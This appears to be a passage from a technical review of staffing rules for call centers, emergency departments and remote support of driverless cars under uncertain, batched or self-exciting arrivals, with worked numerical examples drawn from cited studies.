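A planner with good records at one volume still has to decide how safety staffing should change as the service grows. Under the square-root rule, safety staffing grows with the square root of the load. A linear rule keeps it at a fixed percentage of the load, which is right if the relative uncertainty about the rate stays constant. Hong and colleagues propose a rule in between, based on Taylor's law. If the variance of arrivals grows as the load to the power 1 + α, the standard deviation grows as the load to the power (1 + α)/2, and so should safety staffing. This matches the square-root rule when α is 0 and the linear rule when α is 1.

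The table shows how many people each rule would recommend if the center with a load of 100 and a dispersion ratio of 4 grew. At its current size, that center needs 126 people to meet a 10% target.

| Rule | Power of the load | Staff for a load of 1,000 | Staff for a load of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.5 | 1,081 | 10,256 |
| Power law, with New York's α of 0.21 | 0.605 | 1,103 | 10,416 |
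| Power law, with the Israeli bank's highest α of 0.75 | 0.875 | 1,192 | 11,441 |
| Linear | 1 | 1,256 | 12,563 |

The rules give the same staffing level at the size where the planner measured the variability, but at a hundred times that size, their results differ by more than 2,300 people.

Hong and colleagues compared the rules in simulations with an α of 0.5. They fitted the rival rules to data from a center that received 100 calls an hour and then applied them to larger centers. Calls took ten minutes on average, and the target was for 5% of callers to wait.

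| Rule | Staff for loads of 25, 100 and 400 | Share who waited |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 34, 117, 433 | about 30%, 40%, 50% |
| Linear | 36, 141, 564 | about 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Power law, refined by simulation | 42, 147, 532 | close to 5% at every size |

As the center grew, the square-root rule did worse and the linear rule went from providing too few people to too many. A simpler power-law rule, which assumes that a disturbance to the rate lasts indefinitely, was also inadequate, with about 25% of callers waiting at the largest center. Its fitted model was wrong about how long disturbances last, so it underestimated how variable the rate was.

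The comparison gave the new rule an advantage, however, because Hong and colleagues generated the arrivals from their own model and gave their rule the model's true parameters, while the rival rules used estimates. The simulations show that when the model is right, the new rule works and the others can fail badly. They are weaker evidence about which rule a manager should choose for a real center.

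The researchers also ran a test with real arrivals from New York's 311 line. They estimated the variability from nighttime calls between January and May 2017 and used it to set staffing for all hours from July to November. This is a good test of whether a rule for a quiet service can be extended to a busy one. The data did not include call lengths, so the simulation assumed an average of ten minutes.

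With a 5% target, the refined power-law rule stayed close to the target for most of the day, though it was less accurate during the daytime hours it had not been fitted to. The square-root rule left far too many callers waiting. The linear rule assigned too few people at night and too many during the day.

With a 15% target, the power-law rule overstaffed the early morning and understaffed the late afternoon, when average demand changes quickly. Hong and colleagues reduced these errors by lowering the demand estimates in the morning and raising them in the afternoon. They chose which hours to adjust after seeing where the rule had failed, so the improved result is not an independent test.

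They compared the models' fit to the 311 data using the Akaike information criterion, a standard score in which lower is better and a difference of more than 10 counts as strong evidence. A model with Taylor's law but permanent disturbances scored about 62,238. A model with fading disturbances but without Taylor's law scored 43,181, and a model with both scored 43,162. Taylor's law improved the fit, but by far less than allowing disturbances to fade. Taylor's law matters more for staffing when a planner extends the results to much larger volumes, as in the test from night to day.

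### Why the square root can survive

Sun and Liu also study overdispersed arrivals, but their staffing rule is still a square-root rule. In their model, the standard deviation of the arrival rate grows only with the square root of the average rate. The variance from the rate and the variance from chance therefore both grow in proportion to the load, and the dispersion ratio is the same at every size. At a load of 100, their most variable example has a standard deviation of about 14% of the average rate. The same model gives about 6% at 500 and 1.4% at 10,000.

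Safety staffing still has to be larger than for Poisson arrivals, but by a constant factor. When callers hang up at the same rate as staff finish calls, Sun and Liu's formula gives a factor of √2 in this example, or 41% more.

Their simulations, in which nobody hangs up, show the same pattern. For a load of 500 and a target of 30% of callers waiting, the usual square-root calculation gives 519 people, but 45.6% of callers then wait. With 527 people, the share falls to 32.1%. The usual calculation's error is about the same at smaller loads, with 45.4% of callers waiting at a load of 100 and 48.1% at a load of 20. By contrast, in the example at the start of this section, where the uncertainty was always 10%, the chance of waiting rose from 18% to 45% as the center grew.

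The disagreement is about how relative uncertainty changes as a service grows. Sun and Liu's assumption is plausible if growth means adding callers whose demand varies independently, such as people in unrelated towns. It fails if demand rises in all the towns at once, for example because they use the same bank and its website breaks. The linear rule describes the extreme case in which all of the uncertainty is shared.

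Data from real centers fall between these extremes. Sun and Liu's assumption implies an exponent of 1 for the variance, which is fairly close to New York's 1.21 but far from the 1.61 and 1.75 for the Israeli bank's half-hour counts. A planner who expects a service to grow should therefore check how forecast errors have changed with volume before choosing a rule. Without such records, the square-root rule is the riskier choice because it assumes the largest saving from growth.

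### What the forecast has to provide

All these rules need more than a forecast of average demand. The corrected square-root rule needs a variance, the power-law rule also needs an estimate of how that variance changes with volume, and the newsvendor rule needs a percentile of demand. Harrison and Zeevi suggest a simple way to estimate the distribution. The planner divides past days into half hours, calculates the arrival rate in each, and treats these rates as the possible future rates.

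This method is practical, but past counts include chance variation and predictable differences between days, so they can make the rate look more uncertain than it is. The method also assigns zero probability to any rate higher than those in the records. Whitt accepts that the planner will never know the true distribution and advises looking at how the center would perform at each possible rate, as well as at the average.

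The upper tail of the arrival rate's distribution matters most when the service has a strict target. Heemskerk, Kuhn and Mandjes (2017), in *Rare-Event Analysis of Mixed Poisson Random Variables, and Applications in Staffing*, study a rate that takes a new random value at regular intervals. If the rate changes very often, the highs and lows average out, and the chance of a rare overload depends almost entirely on the average rate. If it changes slowly, an overload usually happens because the rate is unusually high, so the chance of overload depends on the upper tail.

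The cost of misjudging the tail of the demand distribution depends on which percentile the planner needs. Suppose demand is normal with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100 on 98% of days, but a common shock raises it to 2,000 on the other 2%. A planner with a cost ratio of 0.2 needs the 80th percentile, and one who doesn't know about the shocks will schedule 1,084 people. A planner who knows about them would schedule about 1,090, which is hardly different, so the shock days will be expensive either way.

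Suppose instead that unserved requests are 20 times as costly, so the ratio is 0.01. The same planner staffs to the 99th percentile of the normal distribution, which is 1,233 people, and expects an average cost of about $253,000 a day. The actual average is about $560,000, because the center is 767 people short on shock days. Staffing 2,000 people would have been best, at about $400,000 a day. A planner with 100 days of records has a 13% chance of never having seen a shock, and might have removed any that did occur as an outlier.

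## How much can be fixed after a surge has begun?

Most services can still change the number of people on duty after setting a schedule, which the previous section did not allow for. *Optimal call center forecasting and staffing* (Ding and Koole, 2022) describes how call centers usually do this. About four weeks ahead, centers forecast calls and set a staffing level for every 15 or 30 minutes. On the day, managers move people between tasks, call others in or send some home, mostly without a fixed method. Ding and Koole report that centers meet their service target by the end of the day "surprisingly often".

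Such a center makes two staffing decisions. It sets a base staffing level while the arrival rate of requests is still uncertain, then adjusts that level when the rate is better known. By then, extra staff cost more and take time to bring in.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a center has a load of 100, a staff of 113 and requests that take five minutes each. Twenty requests arrive a minute, and the staff can finish 22.6. Then the load jumps to 150, so 30 requests arrive a minute. The backlog grows by 7.4 a minute and reaches about 222 after half an hour. (This ignores the first minute or so, while the 13 spare people are becoming busy.)

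If the manager has 170 people on duty from then on, they finish 34 requests a minute, four more than arrive, and need about 55 minutes to clear the backlog. In general,

time to clear = delay × (load − people at first) / (people later − load),

which here is 30 × 37/20. The table applies the formula to other delays and staffing levels, assuming that the load stays at 150 and nobody gives up.

| Delay before extra people start | Backlog by then | Time to clear with 160 people | With 170 people | With 200 people | Total time requests spend waiting, with 170 people |
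|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 74 | 37 minutes | 19 minutes | 7 minutes | 18 hours |
| 30 minutes | 222 | 111 minutes | 55 minutes | 22 minutes | 158 hours |
| 60 minutes | 444 | 222 minutes | 111 minutes | 44 minutes | 633 hours |
| 120 minutes | 888 | 444 minutes | 222 minutes | 89 minutes | 2,531 hours |

Doubling the delay doubles both the backlog and the time needed to clear it, so the total waiting time quadruples. Extra staff are still useful even if they arrive after the surge ends. If the load falls back to 100 after half an hour, the original 113 people need another 85 minutes to clear the backlog of 222 requests, while 170 people need 16 minutes.

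The delay is the time it takes to notice the surge plus the time it takes to get people working. A large jump is easy to notice. About 100 requests normally arrive in five minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 if arrivals are Poisson, so a count of 150 is five standard deviations above the mean. A manager who watches the count can react within five minutes, but one who relies on half-hourly reports may not notice for half an hour. A rise of 15% is much harder to distinguish from chance and may take half an hour of counts to confirm. This delay matters less, because a load of 115 adds only 24 requests an hour to the backlog.

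Staff who are answering emails or making outgoing calls can switch to incoming calls within minutes. Bringing in people who aren't already working usually takes longer. Ding and Koole mention flexible workers who are available at short notice, especially if they work from home, but someone who has to travel to the center will miss most of a one-hour surge.

### Learning the rate during the day

Often there is no sudden jump, and the whole day is simply busier than forecast. How quickly the early counts reveal this depends on the size of the center. In a mixed Poisson model with a gamma-distributed rate, a manager who starts with a relative uncertainty of *c* and has seen about *n* requests is left with an uncertainty of

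1/√(1/*c*² + *n*).

If *c* is 10%, a center that receives 1,000 calls per half hour reduces its uncertainty to 1.8% within an hour and a half, while one that receives ten calls per half hour only gets it down to 8.8% in the same time. Both figures assume that the deviation lasts all day. If it fades within an hour or two, the morning's calls are much less useful for predicting the afternoon's.

*Intelligent Procedures for Intra-Day Updating of Call Center Agent Schedules* (Mehrotra, Ozlük and Saltzman, 2010) presents a procedure for changing agents' schedules during the day and demonstrates it on data from a real call center. The procedure combines the updated forecast with the existing schedules, the flexibility of each agent's hours and the extra labor cost of each change, so a manager can weigh that cost against the level of service.

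### Why the first schedule should follow a percentile

Ding and Koole show that scheduling for the average forecast is usually a mistake, even when a center can correct the schedule on the day, because adding staff and cutting staff rarely cost the same.

In their model, a manager sets the first schedule from a forecast distribution of the arrival rate, then learns the true rate and adjusts the staff to the right number. Each person called in late costs *u* on top of the normal wage, and each person scheduled but not needed costs *o*. As in the newsvendor rule, the first schedule should cover the arrival rate at the *u*/(*o* + *u*) percentile of the forecast.

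In Ding and Koole's example, a call center expects 100 calls a minute, with a standard deviation of 20, and calls last four minutes. At the average rate, the load is 400, and answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds takes about 411 people. Scheduling someone in advance costs 10, adding someone late costs 15, and sending someone home costs 1. Because a late addition costs 5 more than a scheduled person, the best percentile of the call rate to staff for is 5/(1 + 5), or the 83rd. That is about 119 calls a minute, which takes 488.5 people (the calculation allows fractions).

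Scheduling for the average rate costs 4,300 in total, and scheduling for the percentile costs 4,228. The saving is less than 2%, but it only requires changing a formula. A manager who knew the rate in advance would still have paid 4,107, so scheduling for the percentile removes more than a third of the cost of not knowing the rate.

The best schedule can also be well below the average load. If the center has to pay people in full whether it needs them or not, *o* is 10, the percentile falls to the 33rd, and the first schedule shrinks to about 376 people. Ding and Koole test similar cases for a smaller center that needs 82 people at its average rate. It should schedule 63 if it cannot send anyone home and staff added late cost only 10% extra, but 104 if staff added late cost twice the normal wage and sending people home is cheap. Scheduling at the percentile saves about 5% in the first case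 and 3.5% in the second, compared with scheduling for the average.

Ding and Koole also show that in a large center the cost of correcting staffing levels grows in proportion to the forecast error. If the forecast in the main example is 10% too low, the center has to find about 40 more people, at an extra cost of about 200. If it is 10% too high, sending 40 people home costs about 40. A center should therefore judge its forecasts by the total number of calls they are off by, weighting each call above the forecast five times as much as each call below it. Averaging percentage errors, as many forecasters do, gives too much weight to quiet periods, when a large percentage error may involve only a few people.

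This result assumes that forecast errors stay the same in percentage terms as a center grows. Ding and Koole support the assumption with two weeks of call data, in which the weekly pattern rose and fell in proportion to total volume. That is thin evidence, because the pattern can scale with volume even if forecast errors do not.

A more serious limitation for surges is that, in the model, the center always has the right number of people by the time the calls arrive. The model includes the wages of staff added late but not the time callers wait before those staff start, and that waiting is all of the harm in the backlog example.

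### Sending the overflow to a vendor

A company can avoid the call-in delay by co-sourcing, which means passing some of its calls to an outside firm as they arrive. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (Koçağa, Armony and Ward, 2014) studies a center that sets its own staff before it knows the arrival rate and pays a vendor a fixed fee for each call it passes on. When the center cannot serve a caller at once, it must either pay the fee or let the caller wait and risk the caller hanging up.

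Using both its own staff and a vendor is worthwhile for a company only if the vendor's fee is higher than the cost of an employee for the length of a call and lower than the cost of losing a caller. If the fee is below that range, the company should have no staff of its own, and if it is above, the company should never use the vendor.

When the fee is in between, the best policy is to let callers wait until the number in the system reaches a threshold, then send any further calls to the vendor. The threshold depends on the day's arrival rate. In most of the numerical tests, an employee costs 0.1 for the length of a call, the vendor charges 1, and a lost caller costs 5. With 121 people on duty, under the formula that Koçağa and colleagues derive, the center starts sending calls to the vendor at about five waiting callers when the load is 100, but at only one or two when it is 130. On the busier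 day, the staff will have enough work without another waiting caller, so keeping the caller gains little and risks a hang-up.

Koçağa and colleagues propose setting the number of the company's own staff to the load plus β times the square root of the load, with β chosen to minimize the expected cost over all possible arrival rates. They prove that this rule, combined with the threshold, approaches the lowest possible cost as the center grows, provided that uncertainty about the arrival rate is about as large as chance variation. At a load of 10,000, that means an uncertainty of around 1%, which is far lower than at most centers. The proof also assumes that the arrival rate is constant, that the manager knows it when choosing the threshold, and that call lengths and the times callers are willing to wait are exponentially distributed.

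The numerical study therefore matters more than the proof for large centers. The table shows how far each rule's cost exceeds the minimum when the average load is 100. Koçağa and colleagues gave the two simpler rules the best possible overflow policy to make the comparison fair.

| Possible loads, all equally likely | Best own staff | Rule of Koçağa and colleagues | Square-root rule for a known rate | Newsvendor rule |
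|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 119 | 0.01% | 0% | 40% |
| 90 to 110 | 121 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 16% |
| 50 to 150 | 147 | 0.06% | 19% | 1.2% |
| 10 to 190 | 178 | 0.06% | 43% | 0.4% |

The proposed rule does well in all these tests, including those far outside the range of the proof. Its largest gap is about 1.5%, when the vendor costs 100 times as much as employees. But it resembles the usual square-root rule only in form. For the widest range of loads, β is 7.6, compared with 1.9 when the load is known, and a manager has to recalculate β whenever the center's size or uncertainty changes.

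The vendor replaces few of the center's own staff in these tests because it costs ten times as much per call as an employee. With loads between 50 and 150, the best number of employees is 147, almost enough for the busiest day. If the vendor costs only twice as much, that number falls to 100. A newsvendor calculation suggests that having the vendor lowers total costs by about 14% in that case, but by only 3% when it costs ten times as much.

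Koçağa and colleagues assume that the vendor can take any number of calls at the same fee. They say this is reasonable if the vendor has ample capacity or so many clients that one company's calls hardly affect it. They do not know how well their rule would work with a vendor whose capacity is limited.

### Planning surge nurses from predictions

Hospitals often fill gaps by calling in surge nurses shortly before a shift, at higher pay. In *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, Hu, Chan and Dong (2025) work out how many nurses to schedule weeks ahead and how many to add once a better forecast is available. The hospital in their model can add nurses but cannot cancel shifts.

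The hospital should set its base staffing so that the chance of needing surge nurses equals the base wage divided by the surge wage. If surge nurses earn one and a half times the base wage, the hospital should need them on two shifts out of three. Before each shift, it adds enough nurses to cover the predicted load plus a margin for random variation, proportional to the square root of that load.

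In a simulation with an average load of 100 and a standard deviation of about 32% in the arrival rate, this rule schedules 94 people and adds 19 surge staff on average. The newsvendor rule without surge staff schedules 150. Allowing surge staff reduces total costs by 17% to 20%, depending on how much treatment times vary. The savings shrink as surge pay rises and almost disappear when it reaches six times the base wage.

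How much can be fixed also depends on how accurate the late forecast is. Hu, Chan and Dong kept the total uncertainty the same and varied how much of it the late forecast could resolve. When the standard deviation of the remaining error rose from 10% to 70% of the original uncertainty, the cost of the best policy they tested rose by 19%. At 50% and above, treating the late forecast as exact cost more than using no surge staff.

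They then simulated a year at the Milstein emergency department in New York, which treats more than 90,000 patients a year. The early forecast used only the day of the week and whether it was a day or night shift. The late forecast added recent arrivals, the severity of patients' conditions, the weather and Google searches for "flu" and "depression". This reduced the typical error from 15.9 to 14.0 patients per 12-hour shift, about 12%. The two-step plan cost 10% to 16% less than a newsvendor schedule without surge nurses that met the same targets for waiting and for patients who leave unseen, a saving of about $1.6 million to $3.1 million a year.

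The modest improvement in the forecast probably explains only part of this saving, because the surge decision also took account of how many patients were already in the department, which the base schedule could not do. The simulation also favored the plan because Hu, Chan and Dong fitted the forecast to the same year they simulated, let the hospital decide just before the shift, and assumed that it could always find the nurses it wanted. They also compared the plan with a schedule that had no surge nurses, although the hospital was already using such nurses.

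### Paying people to be on call

Hu, Chan and Dong suggest that a hospital could pay nurses a small amount to be on call, and the full surge wage only if it needs them. The earlier newsvendor example can illustrate the savings. The number of people needed averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100. A scheduled person costs $200 a shift, and each missing person costs $1,000 in lost work. Suppose an on-call person receives $20 for being available and another $300 if called.

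Scheduling someone costs $200, while keeping them on call costs $20 plus another $300 if they are called in, so scheduling is cheaper if the chance of needing them is above 60%. Keeping one more person on call is worthwhile if the chance of needing them is above about 3%, because it costs $20 and saves $700 when they are needed ($1,000 of lost work minus the $300 for calling them in). The center should therefore schedule about 975 people and keep 215 on call. This lowers its average cost per shift from $228,000 to about $216,000, which removes about 40% of the cost of uncertainty. But this calculation assumes that everyone on call comes when asked and starts before any work is lost.

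### When the reserve does not come

Practice can be far from that assumption, as a hospital pilot shows. In *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (2025), Hu, Chan and colleagues tested the two-step method in a large emergency department in the summer of 2022. They recorded 57 days under the old system and then 69 under the new one. Each day, nursing managers received an email with a forecast and a recommended number of nurses for the next day.

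Staffing costs were $162 an hour lower during the trial, after adjustment for patient numbers, waiting times and other factors. That is equivalent to about $1.4 million a year. The average wait rose by about four minutes, from 0.49 to 0.55 hours, while other measures such as length of stay did not change significantly.

However, managers reported that they could not find enough nurses for 40.6% of the day shifts and followed the recommendation for only 17.4%. On average, the department had 3.5 fewer nurses on duty than recommended. It had about 18.6 on duty during the trial, so the recommended level must have been about 22, slightly more than the 21 on duty before. Much of the saving may therefore have come from unfilled posts. The pilot had no comparison hospital, and the department's nursing staff shrank from 60 to 53 between the two periods, so it is weak evidence that the method itself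 saves money. It is much better evidence that a reserve can fail even with a day's notice. The hospital offered the same extra pay however late it called, and Hu and colleagues suggest paying more for shorter notice.

A backlog takes much longer to clear if only some of the extra staff come. In the backlog example, the manager needs 57 extra people to go from 113 to 170, which clears the backlog in 55 minutes. If only 43 come, the staff is 156 and clearing the backlog takes about three hours. If fewer than 37 come, the backlog keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts.

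Extra staff also have to be able to do the work. Many hospitals keep a pool of nurses who can move between inpatient wards, but Hu, Chan and Dong left such nurses out of their model because emergency nurses need specific training. A service that wants to use staff from another department has to train them before the surge, because training them after it starts adds to the delay.

The event that causes a surge can also make a reserve unavailable. A storm that fills an emergency department may keep nurses from getting to work, and neighboring hospitals may be calling the same agencies. A vendor with many clients can spare capacity for one of them as long as the others have normal demand. If the vendor answers help requests for several companies that use copies of the same AI model, a situation the model has trouble with could cause overflow from all of them at once.

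## What changes when requests arrive together, and does a larger pool help?

A batch gives a manager no time to call anyone in, so the people already on duty have to handle it. The earlier example with batches of four assumed that every request took exactly six minutes, so all four requests in a batch finished at once. Handling times usually vary, so requests in a batch finish at different times, and the batch has a smaller effect on the number of people busy.

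Suppose batches of *B* requests arrive as a Poisson process at a rate λ, and staff are unlimited. Handling times average 1/μ and are exponential, which means that a request in progress is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already taken. A request that arrived *x* minutes ago is then still in progress with probability *p* = e^(−μ*x*). The number of requests left from a batch of that age is binomial, with

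average = *Bp*, and average of the square = *Bp* + *B*(*B* − 1)*p*².

For Poisson batches, the mean number of people busy is λ times the average summed over all ages, and the variance is λ times the average square summed in the same way. Over all ages, *p* adds up to 1/μ and *p*² to 1/(2μ), so

mean = λ*B*/μ

variance = λ*B*(*B* + 1)/(2μ)

dispersion ratio = (*B* + 1)/2.

*On the Distributions of Infinite Server Queues with Batch Arrivals* (Daw and Pender, 2018) derives the same mean and variance, and also the full distribution. It treats the number of people busy as a sum of separate Poisson counts. When a batch has *j* requests left, *j* people are working on them, so the next one finishes after 1/(*j*μ) on average. The number of batches with exactly *j* requests left is therefore Poisson with a mean of λ/(*j*μ).

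If batches of 100 requests arrive on average once per average handling time, the mean load is 100. The dispersion ratio is 50.5, so the variance is 5,050 and the standard deviation is about 71, compared with 10 when requests arrive singly. At any moment, an average of one batch has exactly one request left, while a batch with all 100 requests still in progress is present only 1% of the time. The rule of Heemskerk and colleagues, which uses the true variance in the square-root term, gives about 191 people for a 10% target. Using the variance for single requests would give 113.

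When batch sizes vary, their effect is larger than the average size suggests. The formula then uses the average of *B*² divided by the average of *B* in place of *B*. If 99 out of 100 arrivals are single requests and the other is a batch of 100, the average size is only about 2, but the dispersion ratio is 26. Using the average size alone would give a ratio of 1.5.

### Why staff have to grow with the batch

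Daw and colleagues developed their theory of large batches for remote support in which a driverless car sends many simulated scenarios to overseers at once. Several people may judge the same scenario to check one another's answers. Larger batches make the car safer because they cover more of what might happen, so the researchers wanted to know how staffing should change as batches grow.

In their model, *n* is the batch size and the center has *c* × *n* people, enough to handle *c* full batches at once. When everyone is busy, requests wait in order of arrival. Daw and colleagues then let *n* grow without changing when batches arrive, and count the work in batches instead of requests.

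In the limit, the queue behaves like a reservoir whose level rises by one with each new batch and falls smoothly between batches. While the level is above *c*, all staff are busy and it falls at a constant rate. Below *c*, some staff are free and it falls more slowly as fewer requests remain. The fall is smooth because the random lengths of thousands of requests average out. The timing of the batches stays random because there are no more batches than before. For a service with unlimited staff, *Establishing Convergence of Infinite-Server Queues with Batch Arrivals to Shot-Noise Processes* proves a stronger version of this limit, which covers the whole path of the queue over any finite period.

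The chance that everyone is busy therefore depends only on *c*, and a center whose batches double in size needs twice as many people to keep that chance the same. It needs fewer extra people if the load grows through more frequent batches instead. With the normal approximation and a 10% target, the example changes as follows when the load grows tenfold.

| Arrivals | Mean load | Standard deviation | People needed | Extra people, as a share of the load |
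|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 100, one per handling time | 100 | 71 | 191 | 91% |
| Batches of 100, ten per handling time | 1,000 | 225 | 1,288 | 29% |
| Batches of 1,000, one per handling time | 1,000 | 707 | 1,907 | 91% |

A later version of the paper, *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), examines services in which both the size and the frequency of batches grow. If the batch size grows as the load to the power ν, safety staffing has to grow as the load to the power (1 + ν)/2. This is the same power as in the rule based on Taylor's law, with ν in place of α. The researchers calculate that at a load of 100,000, even batches of ten require nearly 700 more people than requests that arrive singly.

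They also reject two shortcuts. The first treats the requests as single arrivals at the same overall rate. In the example, it gives 115 people for a 10% chance that everyone is busy, while the formula for the reservoir gives 214, because the shortcut doesn't account for requests arriving together. The second finds the staff needed for one request per handling time, which is three people, and multiplies by the batch size to get 300. This doesn't account for people who finish one request early and can take another from the same batch.

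With 214 people, each person is busy only 47% of the time, yet about 21% of requests wait. Reducing that share to 10% would take about 260 people. Many batches arrive when some people are free but fewer than 100, so part of the batch starts at once and the rest queues. With single Poisson arrivals, the share of requests that wait equals the share of time that everyone is busy, but with batches it is higher. The published version of *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) describes low utilization with substantial waiting as typical of large batches. It applies the theory to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City instead of cars, and finds that the tracing agency gained significantly from staffing above national recommendations.

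Strict targets cause a further problem because the number of busy staff does not follow a normal curve when large batches of requests arrive rarely. The table compares the two calculations for the same example, using the imaginary service with unlimited staff.

| Accepted chance that the load exceeds staff | Single requests | Batches of 100, normal curve | Batches of 100, reservoir limit |
|---|---|---|---|
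| 10% | 113 | 191 | 197 |
| 1% | 123 | 265 | 308 |
| 0.1% | 131 | 320 | 402 |

Staffing based on the normal curve is adequate for a 10% target but leaves the center about 80 people short for a 0.1% target. Meeting the 0.1% target means preparing for several batches in quick succession, which is much more likely than the normal curve implies.

### How many people the driverless cars would need

Daw and colleagues estimated the staffing needed for all the traffic in the ten largest US metropolitan areas at the busiest hour. They assumed that every car performed as well as Waymo's test cars in 2018, which needed human help about once every 11,154 miles, and that each task took a minute on average. They set the chance that every helper was busy at 0.1%.

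The staffing levels in their January 2020 preprint look too low for that target. The same paper gives a normal approximation, which sets *c* to the mean load in batches plus 3.09 standard deviations. The table compares the preprint's staffing levels with this approximation for four of the areas.

| Metropolitan area | Mean load, in batches | Published value of *c* | *c* by the normal approximation | Chance of exceeding the published *c*, by the same approximation |
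|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 23.7 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 16% |
| Los Angeles | 18.1 | 21.5 | 27.5 | 13% |
| Minneapolis | 8.7 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 8% |
| Phoenix | 8.0 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 7% |

The gap seems most likely to come from a numerical error. Daw and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail when batches are rare, but that wouldn't explain the gap, because the true distribution has a heavier upper tail than the normal curve and would require even more people.

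The correction hardly affects their main conclusion that remote support requires far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. If requests arrive in batches of 100, the New York region, with 9.3 million vehicles, would need about 3,430 people at the busiest hour instead of 2,710.

A small fleet benefits less. Daw and colleagues also modeled urban taxis that each drive 70,000 miles a year and need help about once every 5,200 miles, the rate of GM Cruise's test cars in San Francisco. If requests arrive in batches of about 500, remote support requires no more people than using safety drivers would once the fleet reaches 1,000 taxis. If the evening shift lasts 12 hours, such a fleet requests help only about twice an hour, and the tasks keep 16 people busy on average. The center still needs hundreds of people on duty, because it takes 500 to start on every request in a full batch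 at once.

All these batches consist of many tasks from one vehicle. Daw and colleagues did not test the result on many vehicles that each send one request at the same moment. The same mathematics applies if the groups of vehicles arrive independently of one another and the handling times are independent, because the queue is the same whether 100 tasks come from one car or from 100 cars. However, a support center's operator can decide how many scenarios a car sends but cannot control how many cars meet the same flooded road.

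Batch size may also grow with the fleet. If 1% of cars meet the same problem at once, a fleet of 10,000 produces a batch of 100 requests and a fleet of 100,000 produces 1,000. Daw and colleagues conclude that if the number of tasks per incident grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, remote support gains no advantage over safety drivers as the fleet grows. If the number of tasks per incident stays the same while incidents become more frequent, a larger fleet needs fewer overseers per car.

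### Requests that come close together

Vehicles that share a problem will rarely request help at exactly the same second. The effect of this spread depends on how long the burst lasts compared with the handling time. Suppose each burst contains 100 requests, spread uniformly at random over its length, and the mean load is again 100.

| Length of the burst | Dispersion ratio | Standard deviation |
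|---|---|---|
| All at once | 50.5 | 71 |
| One-tenth of a handling time | 49 | 70 |
| One handling time | 37 | 61 |
| Ten handling times | 10 | 31 |

With six-minute requests, a burst that lasts half a minute is almost as bad as a true batch, and one that lasts six minutes is not much better. Daw and colleagues similarly show that bursts behave like batches as they become very short, whether an outside event causes all the requests or each request helps to cause more.

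One request for help can cause others. For example, a driverless car that stops to wait for help may block the cars behind it, which then ask for help too. Such a process is called self-exciting, and the standard model for it is the Hawkes process. In this model, requests arrive at a base rate, each arrival raises the rate by a fixed amount, and the increase then fades.

Let η be the average number of further requests that each request causes directly. One original request leads to η others, which lead to η² more, and so on. If η is below 1, the whole chain contains

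1 + η + η² + ... = 1/(1 − η)

requests on average. Chains vary a lot in length, and over long periods the dispersion ratio of the arrival count is 1/(1 − η)².

| Further requests caused by each request (η) | Average length of a chain | Dispersion ratio of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 |

When η is 0.9 and chains last only a short time compared with the handling time, the number of people busy has a dispersion ratio of 50.5, the same as with fixed batches of 100. The average chain has only 10 requests, but a few are many times larger. The ratio quadruples as η rises from 0.9 to 0.95, so a small error in η has a large effect. When η is 1 or more, the average chain size is infinite and the model has no stable long-run rate.

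A self-exciting burst can look like a common shock in a table of arrivals, but staffing affects it differently. When one stuck car blocks others, answering the first car quickly may prevent the other requests. If a power outage stops all the cars separately, answering one has no effect on the others. In the ordinary Hawkes model, follow-up requests do not depend on how long the first one waits, so the model would underestimate the harm from having too few people where quick answers prevent requests.

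### When every request takes a long time

The calculations so far assume that the time each request in a batch takes is independent of the others. But requests that share a cause may all be hard for the same reason. Pang and Whitt (2012), in *Infinite-server queues with batch arrivals and dependent service times*, show that this dependence affects the variance of the number of people busy but not the mean. *The Impact of Dependent Service Times on Large-Scale Service Systems* reports the same for successive requests that do not arrive in batches.

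In the example with batches of 100, suppose handling times still vary from batch to batch as before, but all requests in a batch take the same time. The requests in each batch then finish together, which raises the dispersion ratio from 50.5 to 100 and the standard deviation from 71 to 100.

The queue also depends on how handling times within a batch are related. Daw and colleagues simulated batches of 1,000 requests in which some requests copied the handling time of another request in the same batch. Copying the first request changed the queue noticeably. Copying the previous request had less effect, because each request that drew a new time ended the run of identical times. A problem that is new to everyone probably resembles the first case, since a single cause lengthens the handling time of every request.

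Daw and colleagues cite an early test of look-ahead assistance by Lundgard and others, in which people's response times varied significantly even for a single simulated scenario, and the best answers often came from the slowest people. Waiting for those answers would lengthen the handling time, so an operator may have to choose between a good answer and a quick one.

*Non-Stationary Queues with Batch Arrivals* (2020) notes that an existing formula for unlimited staff allows any dependence within a batch, as long as different batches are independent. An unfamiliar problem that lasts for hours and slows one batch after another can violate that condition.

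A surge can also raise the average handling time, which these models hold fixed. Suppose a center has 113 people and a steady load of 100, so 13 people are free on average. An extra batch of 100 six-minute requests adds 600 minutes of work, which the 13 free people can complete in about 46 minutes. If each request takes 18 minutes because nobody has seen the problem before, they need about two hours and 18 minutes. Planners who estimate handling times from ordinary days will miss this increase even if they forecast the number of requests correctly.

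### What a larger pool saves

Merging centers saves less when their requests share a cause, because one center is less often quiet while another is busy. The correlation between the centers' loads determines how much of the saving remains.

Let *n* centers have equal loads, each with a standard deviation of *s*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the total is the sum of the *n* separate variances plus a covariance of *rs*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs:

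variance of the total = *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²

standard deviation of the total = *s* × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

For 100 centers, the standard deviation of the total is 10 times that of one center if *r* is 0, 33 times if *r* is 0.1, and 100 times if *r* is 1. Safety staffing increases by the same factor. The table shows the safety staffing the merged center needs as a share of what the separate centers need together.

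| Correlation | 10 centers | 100 centers | 10,000 centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 14% | 10% |
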